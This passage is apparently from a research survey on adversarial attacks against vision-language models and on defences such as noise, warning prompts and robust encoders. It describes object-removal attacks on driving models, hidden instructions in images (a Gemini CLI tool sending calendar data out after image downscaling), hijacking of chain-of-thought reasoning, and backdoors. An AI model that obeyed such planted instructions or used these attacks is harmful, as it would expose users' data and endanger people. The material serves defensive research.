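Models that control vehicles or robots turn their answers into actions, and a subtle error can do more damage than a large one. *ADVEDM* (2025) notes that earlier attacks make a model misread the whole scene. One driving model under such an attack described a plate of fruit and a cat on a table, concluded that this had nothing to do with a road, and made no decision, which at least alerts the system to an error.

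ADVEDM removes one object from the model's perception or adds one, and is designed to leave the rest of the scene intact. In tests of both versions on the same traffic scene, the model still recognised the green light. Its decision was to accelerate when the attack removed the truck ahead and to brake when the attack added a pedestrian. The attacker needs access to the vision encoder, which is often a public one such as CLIP's, but not to the language model, which a company may have trained on its own data.

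The researchers used a budget of 8/255 and 100 images for each of two driving datasets and a robot-arm task:

| Attack success rate, averaged over four models | Driving (Dolphins) | Driving (DriveLM) | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVEDM, object removed | 74.5% | 80.8% | 68.8% |
| ADVEDM, object added | 71.5% | 76.3% | 64.5% |

Three earlier attacks had success rates of 14% to 20% on the driving datasets because they were too destructive. When the task was to describe a picture, they succeeded 74% to 85% of the time, compared with 70% and 77% for ADVEDM, but the descriptions kept fewer than 20% of the other objects. Under ADVEDM, the descriptions kept 67% of the other objects after a removal and 72% after an addition. ADVEDM therefore leaves the rest of the scene only approximately intact, although some objects may be missing just because the model worded its second description differently.

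Restoring the vectors could in principle undo ADVEDM, because the attack is still a small change to an existing picture. But the defences built for CLIP seem poorly suited to it. TTC and ATAC both rely on how a single vector for the whole image moves, whereas ADVEDM leaves most of the scene unchanged. TAPT's alignment loss compares only averages, and a street without a truck can match those averages about as well as a street with one. A suitable defence would have to correct individual patches. ADVEDM's experiments include no defences, so this remains untested.

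MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring result for driving in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*. They trained six multimodal models, including LLaVA, on three driving tasks and compared them with specialised networks under three attacks that alter the scene itself: shadows on traffic signs, a patch that looks like dirt on the road, and camouflage paint on cars.

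| Accuracy lost under attack, in percentage points | Specialised networks | Multimodal models, average | Multimodal models, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (shadows) | 39.1 and 73.1 | 12.7 | 8.6 to 15.8 |
| Steering direction (road patch) | 40.4 | 7.8 | 0.3 to 14.3 |
| Finding vehicles (camouflage) | 34.7 | 5.4 | 0.1 to 7.1 |

The abstract gives the multimodal models' average loss as under 8%, but the detailed results show averages of 8.7 points for models trained on one task and 8.3 for models trained on all three. The reported accuracy of one model, NVILA, on shadowed signs also differs between the introduction (about 98%) and the main results (86%). Neither discrepancy changes the comparison, because the specialised networks lost several times as much as the multimodal models.

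Both studies can be right, because a multimodal model can resist attacks made for a lane detector and still be easy to fool with attacks computed on its own encoder. Other researchers had designed the shadows, patches and camouflage to fool specialised networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not adapt them to multimodal models. The specialised networks in the comparison resemble the original targets much more closely than LLaVA does. CroPA also had near-zero success on models with a different design. ADVEDM, by contrast, computes each image on the same encoder that the victim model uses.

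The attacks also differ in the access they require. ADVEDM changes the digital image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker must break into the connection between camera and model, whereas anyone can cast a shadow on a sign. The researchers concede that this requirement limits ADVEDM's use and leave physical versions to future work. Neither paper tests a physical attack designed for a multimodal model, which is the experiment that would settle how safe these driving models are.

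Restoring the vectors is of little use against shadows and paint, because they are physically present when the camera takes the picture and no clean version of the image exists. Altering the image can even reduce accuracy further. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues applied random crops to shadowed signs, the two specialised sign classifiers lost another 25.4 and 14.5 points of accuracy. JPEG compression, a common way to remove faint noise, lowered their accuracy by 11.8 and 8.0 points.

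### Legible text in the picture

The best-known attack with legible text needs no computation. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Text in CLIP's training images often names the object shown, so CLIP treats a written word as strong evidence of what the picture contains.

Text in an image can do harm by stating something false, like the note on the apple, or by giving the model an order. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a noticeboard and asks when the library opens, but one notice tells any AI system to reply that the library has closed for good. The model receives the question and the notice as vectors in the same sequence, and nothing in LLaVA's design marks the question as an instruction and the notice as part of the scene.

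Text in an image can affect a model even if the model cannot read it well. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5 images of typed text that it could not transcribe, but some of its image vectors were still closest to the vectors of words such as "method" and "illegal", which matched the meaning of the text. Newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL read the same images correctly. This makes them more useful for signs and documents, but it also means that they receive an instruction in an image word for word.

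An attack that puts writing in the picture is the clearest case in which restoring the image vectors cannot help, because the vectors already represent the picture correctly. A perfect encoder would pass on the attacker's text more faithfully than a poor one. The perturbation budget does not apply either, since a printed word changes a few pixels a great deal and is meant to be visible.

Random crops might remove the attacker's text, but they could just as easily remove the text the user asked about, such as a shop's opening hours. Erasing all writing would make the model useless for TextVQA and for most documents. The model has to decide which text to obey after the encoder, for example in the language model, aided by a written instruction to treat text in the image only as content.

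### Attacks on the chain of reasoning

Many multimodal models write out a chain of reasoning, or rationale, before they answer. An attacker can target the answer, the rationale or the step from one to the other. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares three such attacks on multiple-choice questions. The first targets only the letter of the answer, and the second targets both the letter and the rationale. The third, called stop-reasoning, makes the model skip the rationale and give a wrong letter, even though the instruction asks for reasoning.

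The researchers used only questions that each model had answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy before the attack was 100%. The budget was 16/255.

| Accuracy under attack | Answer | Answer and rationale | Stop-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, everyday scenes (A-OKVQA) | 36.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, school science (ScienceQA) | 57.0% | 49.3% | 22.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), everyday scenes | 16.1% | 29.1% | 2.9% |
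| MiniGPT-4 (7B), school science | 31.5% | 44.4% | 11.2% |

When LLaVA answered without reasoning, attacking only the answer reduced its accuracy to about 1% on both datasets. The rationale therefore made the attack less effective, and removing it restored most of the attack's strength.

Attacking the rationale directly worked less well, and on MiniGPT-4 it was less effective than ignoring the rationale. The attack is optimised for any change to the original reasoning, so many of the changes it produces can be to details that don't matter. Wang, Han and colleagues reviewed 100 examples per model and found that successful attacks had usually changed a fact the answer depended on, while examples with only trivial changes tended to keep the right answer.

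When attacks aimed only at the answer letter succeeded, the rationale also changed in 98% of cases for LLaVA and in all cases for MiniGPT-4. In one example, the rationale described a panda as a monkey wearing sunglasses. A person who can see the picture would spot this at once, but software that only checks whether the answer follows from the rationale would miss it because the two agree.

Stop-reasoning is easier to notice because the answer comes without a rationale. Wang, Han and colleagues say that rejecting every such answer is still not a good defence, since models also skip the reasoning on simple pictures and the check would raise too many false alarms.

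In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a more recent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a budget of only 4/255. Its accuracy on samples from three sets of visual questions fell from 42–73% to 9–18%. Some of this drop did not depend on the attacker choosing pixel changes carefully, since random changes lowered accuracy on one of the sets, MMStar, from 56% to 30%.

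They also attacked three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Accuracy fell from 55–73% to 0.3–11%. The hidden reasoning steps hardly changed under attack, and replacing them with zeros made almost no difference to accuracy. The attack changes which answer the model is likely to give at the end of the question, before the reasoning begins. The answer seems to have been largely determined by then, so the attacker did not need to corrupt the reasoning.

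All of these attacks work through small pixel changes, so a defence that restored the image vectors would repair the rationale along with the answer. That defence would not work against a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) considers an attacker who trains a model and releases its weights. The model behaves normally until a picture contains a certain visual trigger, then writes reasoning that leads to the attacker's answer and appears to justify it.

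The fault here lies in the model's weights, and the encoder may represent the trigger accurately. Cropping or blurring the image could destroy the trigger by chance, but correcting the vectors of an accurately encoded image would not help. The paper proposes monitoring the reasoning by relating the uncertainty that builds up along the chain to changes in the model's favoured answer. According to the survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), research on attacks and defences for multimodal reasoning models was still at an early stage.

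### Images that keep the model writing

A classifier does the same amount of work for every picture, but a language model keeps generating text until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer. An attacker can waste the provider's computing time by altering the image to make that token unlikely, and the answer may still be correct. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) made answers about eight times longer on average with barely visible changes to the images.

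Long answers are slow to produce because a model generates its tokens one after another. A model with 7 billion parameters reads about 14 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes an Nvidia A100 at least 7 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 7 seconds, while processing the image takes about 0.05 seconds. Providers reduce the cost per user by serving many requests at once, but a long answer still occupies memory that other requests could use.

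This attack depends on small pixel changes, as CroPA does, so restoring the image vectors would address it. However, the defence could easily use more computation than it saves. By the estimate given earlier, tuning a prompt on 64 views takes about 600 trillion operations per question, whereas writing 1,000 extra tokens takes about 14 trillion.

Limiting the length of answers takes far less computation and works however the attacker altered the image. It suits short questions about pictures, which a sentence or two can answer. The limit is harder to set for models that reason at length, because a hard problem can need thousands of tokens. *From Perception to Reasoning* lists attacks on the length of reasoning as one of four main types of attack on reasoning models, alongside attacks on the correctness of the answer.

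### Pictures that change when the system shrinks them

The model often receives a different picture from the one the user sees. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so software has to shrink a photograph of 3,024 by 3,024 pixels by a factor of nine in each direction. Each pixel the model receives stands for 81 in the original. Some shrinking methods average all 81, while the simplest keeps one and discards the rest. With that method, about 1.2% of the original pixels determine the model's entire input. An attacker who controls those pixels can hide one picture inside another, and a person looking at the full-size version may notice only slight graininess.

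In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this effect to attack several Google products with pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions once the software had shrunk them. In one demonstration, Gemini's command-line tool followed the hidden instructions and sent data from the user's calendar to an outside address. The tool was configured to take such actions without asking the user to confirm them.

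Cropping can create a similar mismatch without any hidden pattern. CLIP's standard preprocessing keeps only the central square of a picture, so a correction printed near the edge may never reach the model. Systems that cut a large picture into tiles and enlarge them can let the model read text that was too small for the user to notice.

A defence that restores the image vectors comes too late here, because the encoder receives only the shrunken picture and its vectors are correct for that picture. If the picture contains instructions, the problem is the same as with any other legible text. A provider can address the attack in the preparation step by using a shrinking method that takes every pixel into account, refusing pictures that are too large, or showing the user exactly the version that the model will receive.

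## Robust encoders, noise and warning instructions in LLaVA

A defence can bring the image vectors closer to those of the unaltered picture by changing the picture before the encoder processes it, or by using an encoder trained so that attacks hardly move its vectors. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik and colleagues tested both approaches on the same questions, along with written instructions that warn the model about tampering. Their study is the most direct comparison of test-time and training-time defences for VQA, although it does not cover prompt tuning.

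### Two attacks of different strength

Malik and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 500 random images from each of six datasets: VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz and OKVQA for question answering, and COCO and Flickr30k for captioning. The attacker had access to all the model's weights, including those of whichever encoder it contained, and a perturbation budget of 4/255 or 8/255.

The weaker of their two attacks is a single 100-step run of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically. It lowers the probability of only one reference answer. VQA datasets store answers from several people, so an image that stops LLaVA from answering "yellow" may still lead it to answer "gold" and get credit.

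The stronger attack, which they call an ensemble, follows a procedure from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024). It runs APGD against several reference answers in turn and sets aside each image once its score falls below a threshold. It then attacks the remaining images with more precise arithmetic, which takes longer but gives better gradients. For VQA, Schlarmann and colleagues also added runs that steer the model towards a chosen wrong answer.

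The results depend heavily on the choice of attack. At 8/255, LLaVA without a defence averaged 12.5% on the four VQA datasets under the single run (26.3% on VQAv2) and 0% under the ensemble.

In the earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, the good scores for small shifts and rotations seem to come from an attack closer in strength to the single run than to the ensemble. Their attack left undefended LLaVA with 30.3% on VQAv2 at 4/255, close to the 28.4% it kept under the single run. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, reports 0.5% under the ensemble at the same budget.

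### Random noise

Malik and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise to each image just before LLaVA processed it. Under the ensemble attack, this raised ordinary LLaVA's accuracy from near zero to a level they describe as comparable with that of LLaVA models with robust encoders. Most of those models averaged between 13% and 30% on the VQA datasets at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly. The defence needs only one pass through the model and no gradients.

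In tests by Xing and colleagues, noise helped much less when CLIP was used as a classifier. Noise strength probably explains much of the difference, since Xing and colleagues used noise of at most 4/255, while Malik and colleagues attribute their gains to strong random changes.

It isn't obvious that noise should help at all. Suppose that a model's score were simply a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights that all have the same size s. An attack moves every value in the harmful direction, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. For an attack and uniform noise with the same limit ε, the typical changes in the score are

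$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = \varepsilon\, s\, d, \qquad \Delta_{\text{noise}} \approx \varepsilon\, s\, \sqrt{d/3}$$

If the encoder computed a weighted sum of the roughly 339,000 pixel values in a LLaVA-1.5 image, the attack would change the score about 1,000 times as much as the noise, and noise could not undo it. Noise can help a real encoder only because the encoder is far from a weighted sum. The attacker's pattern works in a narrow region, and further changes can easily move the image out of it.

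The measurements by Malik and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared the image vectors of each clean picture with those of its attacked version after projection into the language model's input. As they added stronger noise to the attacked version, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The attacked vectors were still far from the clean ones, but the change was large enough to recover many answers.

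On COCO photographs, noise also moved the vectors of attacked images further than those of clean ones. This is compatible with the "false stability" that Xing and colleagues use to detect attacks, because they measured the effect of weak noise. An attacked image can be unusually stable under weak noise and unusually unstable under strong noise. ReACT-CLIP relies on the difference between the two responses.

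Strong noise lowers LLaVA's scores even without an attack. When Malik and colleagues raised Gaussian noise from the mildest to the harshest of five levels in a separate test, ordinary LLaVA lost 19% of its score on VQAv2 and 17% on OKVQA. The defender therefore has to find a level that disrupts the attack without hiding the parts of the image the question is about.

To test the defence against an attacker who expects noise, Malik and colleagues added expectation over transformation to the ensemble attack, averaging the loss over several noisy copies of the image. The range of noise included the levels the defender used. The defence still gave a substantial improvement, a better result than TTC or ATAC achieved against attacks designed for them.

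Malik and colleagues concede that the protection does not extend to a fully adaptive attacker. They don't explain what such an attacker would do beyond averaging over noise. The attacker might average over more noisy copies and take more steps, because a few copies give only a rough estimate of the gradient. Noise is therefore most useful against attackers who have not prepared for it thoroughly.

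### Warning instructions

A written instruction is even easier to add than noise. According to Malik and colleagues, Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the instruction could make multimodal models more robust, but they had used only the single APGD run. Malik and colleagues tried four additions under the ensemble attack at 8/255:

| Type of addition | Text before the request for a caption |
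|---|---|
| Possible attack | A statement that the image could be adversarially perturbed |
| Certain attack | A statement that the image is adversarially perturbed |
| Random string | About 50 meaningless letters and digits |
| Random sentence | A sentence about clouds over an ancient city |

The random additions serve as controls. If a sentence about clouds helps as much as a warning, the benefit comes from changing the text around the image rather than from the warning's meaning.

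The changes brought only marginal gains with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, but helped more when LLaVA already had a robust encoder. This test covered only captions, so the effect of warnings on VQA under the stronger attack is unknown.

Warning instructions are unlikely to help much in VQA too, because they change the question q in p(a | Z(x′), q) but leave the attacked image vectors Z(x′) as they are. If those vectors resemble those of a different scene, a warning cannot supply the missing details. It could at most make the model decline to answer, which VQA accuracy usually counts as an error. With a robust encoder, the vectors still describe the picture fairly well, so a change of wording could help.

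### Encoders that stay close to CLIP

LLaVA's language model learned to use the vectors of one encoder. Anyone who replaces that encoder with a more robust one must either keep the vectors similar or retrain the rest of LLaVA.

TeCoA, an earlier method, fine-tunes CLIP's encoder to classify adversarially perturbed ImageNet images correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with using this encoder in a multimodal model. The training uses only ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the vectors the encoder produces for anything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, while models such as LLaVA use the vector without normalising it.

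Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. It fine-tunes the encoder φ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ<sub>org</sub> is the original CLIP encoder. For each training image x, an inner attack searches for the altered version z whose vector lies furthest from CLIP's original vector for x. Training then moves that vector closer to the original. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give each image CLIP's original vector, even when the image was attacked, and LLaVA would need no further training.

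Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small distance between the new and original vectors limits how much CLIP's similarities to text can change:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

ψ(t) is the text vector. The guarantee covers classification but not LLaVA's answers. Another gap is that the formula concerns CLIP's single vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses a vector for each patch. FARE protects those only indirectly.

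The training took two passes over ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. With the version trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 30.5% on VQAv2 and 10.9% on TextVQA under the multi-stage attack at the same budget, while ordinary LLaVA scored 0% on both. On unaltered images, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on VQAv2 and from 37.1% to 27.6% on TextVQA. Accuracy fell more on TextVQA, which requires reading text, perhaps because an encoder that learns to ignore small changes also learns to ignore fine details such as letters.

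Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, argue against FARE's use of distance because distances between high-dimensional vectors, they say, become nearly uniform and may not separate an attacked copy of an image from an unrelated one. Sim-CLIP instead maximises the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and attacked versions. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the lengths can change freely, which brings back the weakness that Schlarmann and colleagues saw in TeCoA. Sim-CLIP's loss also compares two outputs of the same encoder and has no term comparing them with the original CLIP's. Its vectors stay near CLIP's mainly because the training is short.

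Sim-CLIP outperformed FARE in Hossain and Imteaj's own tests. At 8/255, LLaVA scored 22.3% on OKVQA with Sim-CLIP and 15.3% with FARE. However, their attack appears to have been fairly weak. At 2/255, it reduced undefended LLaVA to 8.3% on OKVQA, while the ensemble attack in *Robust-LLaVA* reduced it to 0.3%.

Malik and colleagues found no clear winner between FARE and Sim-CLIP. Under the ensemble at 8/255, FARE averaged 14.2% and Sim-CLIP 13.1%, a gap that could be due to chance with 500 images per dataset. The comparison may also favour FARE. Malik and colleagues report retraining both encoders for LLaVA's image size, but their Sim-CLIP figures exactly match those in *Robust-LLaVA*, while FARE's score on VizWiz rose from 12.4% to 23.9%.

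A more recent method, AdPO (2025), trains the encoder to favour correct answers on clean images over the answers that attacks produce. Malik and colleagues report that AdPO improves on FARE but is similarly weak under the ensemble attack.

### Large-scale adversarial pretraining

Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP limits robustness. FARE and Sim-CLIP start from an encoder trained without adversarial images, and can change it only a little before LLaVA stops working properly. Their alternative is to use an encoder trained on adversarial images throughout, then run LLaVA's usual two training stages so that the language model adapts to the new encoder's vectors.

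They took such encoders from AdvXL, a project that scaled adversarial training up to web-sized collections of images and text. AdvXL first trained the encoders to match attacked images with their captions, as in CLIP's training. Only some versions then went through further adversarial training on ImageNet labels.

Malik and colleagues chose among encoders before training LLaVA, using a test that takes less compute than the training. They fitted a single linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then used CLIP's text descriptions to classify attacked images. The AdvXL encoders remained robust on many datasets. Encoders that had seen only ImageNet during adversarial training did much worse, even though they resist attacks as ordinary classifiers.

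The test predicted the results in LLaVA well:

| VQA accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unaltered, average | Attacked, average | VQAv2 | TextVQA | VizWiz | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 23.9% | 8.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 4.7% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| AdvXL-G (captions, then ImageNet) | 45.8% | 22.4% | 32.4% | 9.4% | 22.7% | 25.1% |
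| AdvXLCLIP-L (captions only) | 51.9% | 25.9% | 37.6% | 16.4% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 30.2% | 42.8% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 31.4% |

The columns for individual datasets show accuracy under the ensemble attack at 8/255. The table omits an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, which scored only 9.8% on unaltered TextVQA images and 1.2% on attacked ones.

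AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture and size as the encoder in ordinary LLaVA, so its advantage over FARE does not come from a larger model. The extra round on ImageNet seems to do more harm than good. On unaltered images, AdvXL-G scored only 22.6% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, against 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L. This may be because ImageNet labels name objects, while captions can also mention writing, colours and positions.

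The exception is VizWiz, where FARE did slightly better than AdvXLCLIP-L. Some VizWiz questions have no answer, so a model may gain credit by calling a question unanswerable when it cannot make out the image. *Double Visual Defense*, a related study described below, supports this explanation. On unaltered VizWiz images, LLaVA scored higher with either TeCoA or FARE than with ordinary CLIP, though both encoders lowered its accuracy on VQAv2 and TextVQA.

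At 8/255, even the best result, from the last model in the table, was only 42.8% on VQAv2. That is about the same as the 43% that Goyal and colleagues measured for an older model given the question without the image. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it shows that a score of 42.8% doesn't prove the model still recognises most of the picture correctly.

These scores are still stronger evidence of protection than the results for noise. A robust encoder's defence is in its weights, and the attack is already optimised against those weights, so an attacker who knows everything about the model can do little more than use a better optimiser. Noise is applied outside the model, and the gain from it depends on how well the attacker prepares for that step.

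Test-time defences also help less when the encoder is already robust. For the last model in the table, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked image vectors was about 0.95. Adding noise hardly changed this similarity and brought only small further gains. Prompt tuning also added less in TAME's test with the larger version of CLIP. The high similarity does not mean that the remaining differences are harmless, since the attack still turns many of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

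### Adversarial training of the whole model

The last row of the table adds adversarial training during LLaVA's second stage, when the model learns to follow instructions. For every image, a three-step PGD attack at 4/255 first finds a change that makes the correct answer less likely. The model then learns to give the correct answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,a)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(a \mid x+\delta, q)\right]$$

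Only the projection and the language model change, while the encoder stays frozen. The benefit grew with the strength of the attack. At 8/255, the benefit was 1.5 points under the single run and 4.3 under the ensemble, but performance on unaltered images fell by 2.4 points.

When it started from ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered LLaVA's average VQA accuracy from 54.5% to 36.6% on unaltered images and from 12.5% to 5.9% under the single run at 8/255. Accuracy under the ensemble stayed close to zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that the method cannot work when the underlying image vectors are fragile.

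The reason becomes clearer if one considers which vectors an attacker can reach. For a frozen encoder g, these are

$$R(x) = \{\, g(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Suppose one picture shows a yellow shirt and another a blue one. If their sets R overlap, an attacker can give the language model the same vectors for both. No training of the language model can then make both answers right, because its input is the same for both pictures. An ordinary encoder has large sets that probably often overlap or nearly overlap. A robust encoder keeps the sets small, so the language model can learn to ignore the remaining variation.

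Training on overlapping sets can also teach the language model to rely less on the image, since the image vectors often point to a wrong answer while the question remains reliable. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on unaltered VQAv2 images fell from 75.5% to 49.0%, not far above the 43% for a model without the image.

Starting the adversarial training earlier, in the stage that first connects the encoder to the language model, made almost no difference. VQA accuracy under the ensemble was 30.7% instead of 30.2%, and captions became slightly worse. Updating the robust encoder as well lowered accuracy under the strongest attack, from 42.8% to 39.2% on VQAv2 and from 18.4% to 14.8% on TextVQA. It raised accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that the encoder lost some of its robustness in fitting the new training data.

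### Double Visual Defense

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined the same two steps more than a year earlier in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a new version of CLIP, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the start, then used adversarial images again when training LLaVA on instructions. ΔCLIP processed about 5.8 billion samples during training, compared with fewer than 3 million in FARE's two passes over ImageNet. The training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

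| Accuracy of LLaVA | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 26.2% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary LLaVA training | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA trained on attacks at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% | 43.3% | 31.1% | 19.4% |
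| ΔCLIP, LLaVA trained on attacks at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 38.2% | 32.4% | 22.5% |

Under the multi-stage attack by Schlarmann and colleagues, most of the improvement over FARE again came from the encoder. Training LLaVA on attacks added 1 to 11 points, with the largest gain when training and testing both used perturbations of 8/255.

On unaltered images, ΔCLIP scored slightly below the 336-pixel version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses, with 75.9% against 76.6% on VQAv2 and 45.1% against 46.1% on TextVQA. ΔCLIP appears to beat ordinary CLIP in this table, but the baseline there is a smaller model that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, while ΔCLIP takes images of 336 by 336 pixels.

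Wang and colleagues' 52.4% on VQAv2 is higher than the 42.8% that Malik and colleagues reached at the same budget, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The studies drew different samples of images and used encoders of different sizes. Wang and colleagues also trained this model on attacks at 8/255, while Malik and colleagues went no higher than 4/255. Wang and colleagues' version trained at 4/255 scores 43.9%, nearly the same as Malik and colleagues' model.

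The studies agree on the failure with ordinary CLIP, which left Wang and colleagues with a "completely crashed model". They differ on whether to update the encoder while training LLaVA. Wang and colleagues updated it at one twentieth of the normal learning rate and still gained robustness. They did not compare this with a frozen encoder, so the gain might have been larger without the update. The low learning rate could also have limited the kind of harm that Malik and colleagues observed from updating the encoder.

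### Forcing an exact sentence

Robust encoders defend better against targeted attacks, which try to produce a specific sentence, than against untargeted attacks, which try to produce any wrong answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA reply with one of six sentences, including a false claim about vaccines and advice to sell one's stocks. They used 25 images per sentence and 10,000 APGD steps per image. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded against ordinary CLIP and never against FARE. At the same budget, untargeted attacks reduced LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy with FARE to 30.5%.

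FARE's resistance does not last as the perturbation budget grows. Malik and colleagues report that most targeted attacks succeeded against it at 8/255, while their own models suppressed these attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, FARE resisted most targeted attacks at the same budget, but the attacks ran for only 5,000 steps. Schlarmann and colleagues had already found that the number of steps strongly affects the results, and that 500 were far too few for a fair test.

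At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the same as in the CroPA experiments, the attack in *Double Visual Defense* succeeded in 65% of cases with FARE and in 3.3% with the most robust ΔCLIP model. Some of the images that fooled the more robust models contained visible fragments of the target sentence. Apparently, when faint noise no longer moves the vectors far enough, putting the words into the picture works better. Stronger encoders may therefore turn a hidden attack into one with legible text, which a person has a chance of noticing.

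### Mixed encoders and poor photographs

Robust encoders lose some detail, so Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA ordinary CLIP alongside the robust AdvXL-G and let the language model combine the two. Adding CLIP raised average accuracy over VQAv2, VizWiz and OKVQA from 53.6% to 57.8% on unaltered images. Under the single APGD run at 4/255, it lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 17.9%, slightly below the 18.5% for ordinary CLIP alone. The attacker only has to disturb the weaker encoder's vectors, and the language model cannot reliably distinguish them from sound ones.

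An attacker who doesn't know that the provider has replaced the encoder gains very little. Adversarial images computed on ordinary LLaVA at 8/255 cut that model's accuracy on VQAv2 to 32.8%. LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 66.3% on the same images and 66.7% on unaltered ones. The two models share a language model, so the weakness these attacks exploit evidently lies mostly in the encoder.

Resistance to attacks does not always extend to poor photographs. Malik and colleagues damaged VQAv2 images in 15 ways, each at five levels, and measured how much of its score a model lost between the mildest and the harshest. With reduced contrast, ordinary LLaVA lost 13% of its score, FARE 31% and AdvXLCLIP-L 37%. With fog, the losses were 8%, 21% and 18%. AdvXLCLIP-L coped better than ordinary CLIP with noise and JPEG compression, but did worse on eight of the 15 kinds of damage. FARE did worse than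 ordinary CLIP on twelve. For someone who photographs a label in bad light, a robust encoder may cause more errors than attacks would.

FARE and Sim-CLIP make LLaVA more likely to report objects that are not there, a side effect that large-scale adversarial pretraining mostly avoids. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, ordinary CLIP had an average F1 score of 86.4. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. FARE scored 77.1 and Sim-CLIP 74.3, while AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training scored 84.8.

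### Reasoning under attack

The four VQA datasets mostly ask what is visible in a picture. Malik and colleagues show examples from VQAv2 that include "Are there any trees next to the sign?" and a question about whether a game takes place indoors. OKVQA also requires outside knowledge and TextVQA requires reading, but the answer is usually a word or a short phrase. None of the four datasets tests whether a model under attack can work through a chart or carry out several steps in writing.

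Some studies did include reasoning tasks, but only with unaltered images. On the ScienceQA questions that come with a picture, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 64.5% for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and 62.3% with FARE, and they conclude that a robust encoder does not harm reasoning. ScienceQA is a weak test of that claim because it depends little on visual detail. In *Double Visual Defense*, FARE lowered LLaVA's score by only 2 points on ScienceQA but by 19 on TextVQA. On GQA, whose questions combine several objects and relations, FARE lowered the score by 6 points, while ΔCLIP without adversarial training of LLaVA barely lowered it.

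Accuracy on simple questions may overstate how well these defences protect reasoning. If an encoder preserves each relevant detail 80% of the time, a question that needs one detail would be answered correctly about 80% of the time. A comparison that needs three would succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) if the errors are independent. Counting and reading a chart can require many more details.

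Chen, Li and colleagues found that attacks on reasoning models had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began, which suggests that an encoder with stable vectors would prevent much of the damage. The stop-reasoning attack already runs on LLaVA-1.5 with ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, and FARE fits into that model without retraining, so testing this directly would require little more than replacing the encoder and repeating the experiment.

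## Image cleaning, attack detection and cross-checking for multimodal models

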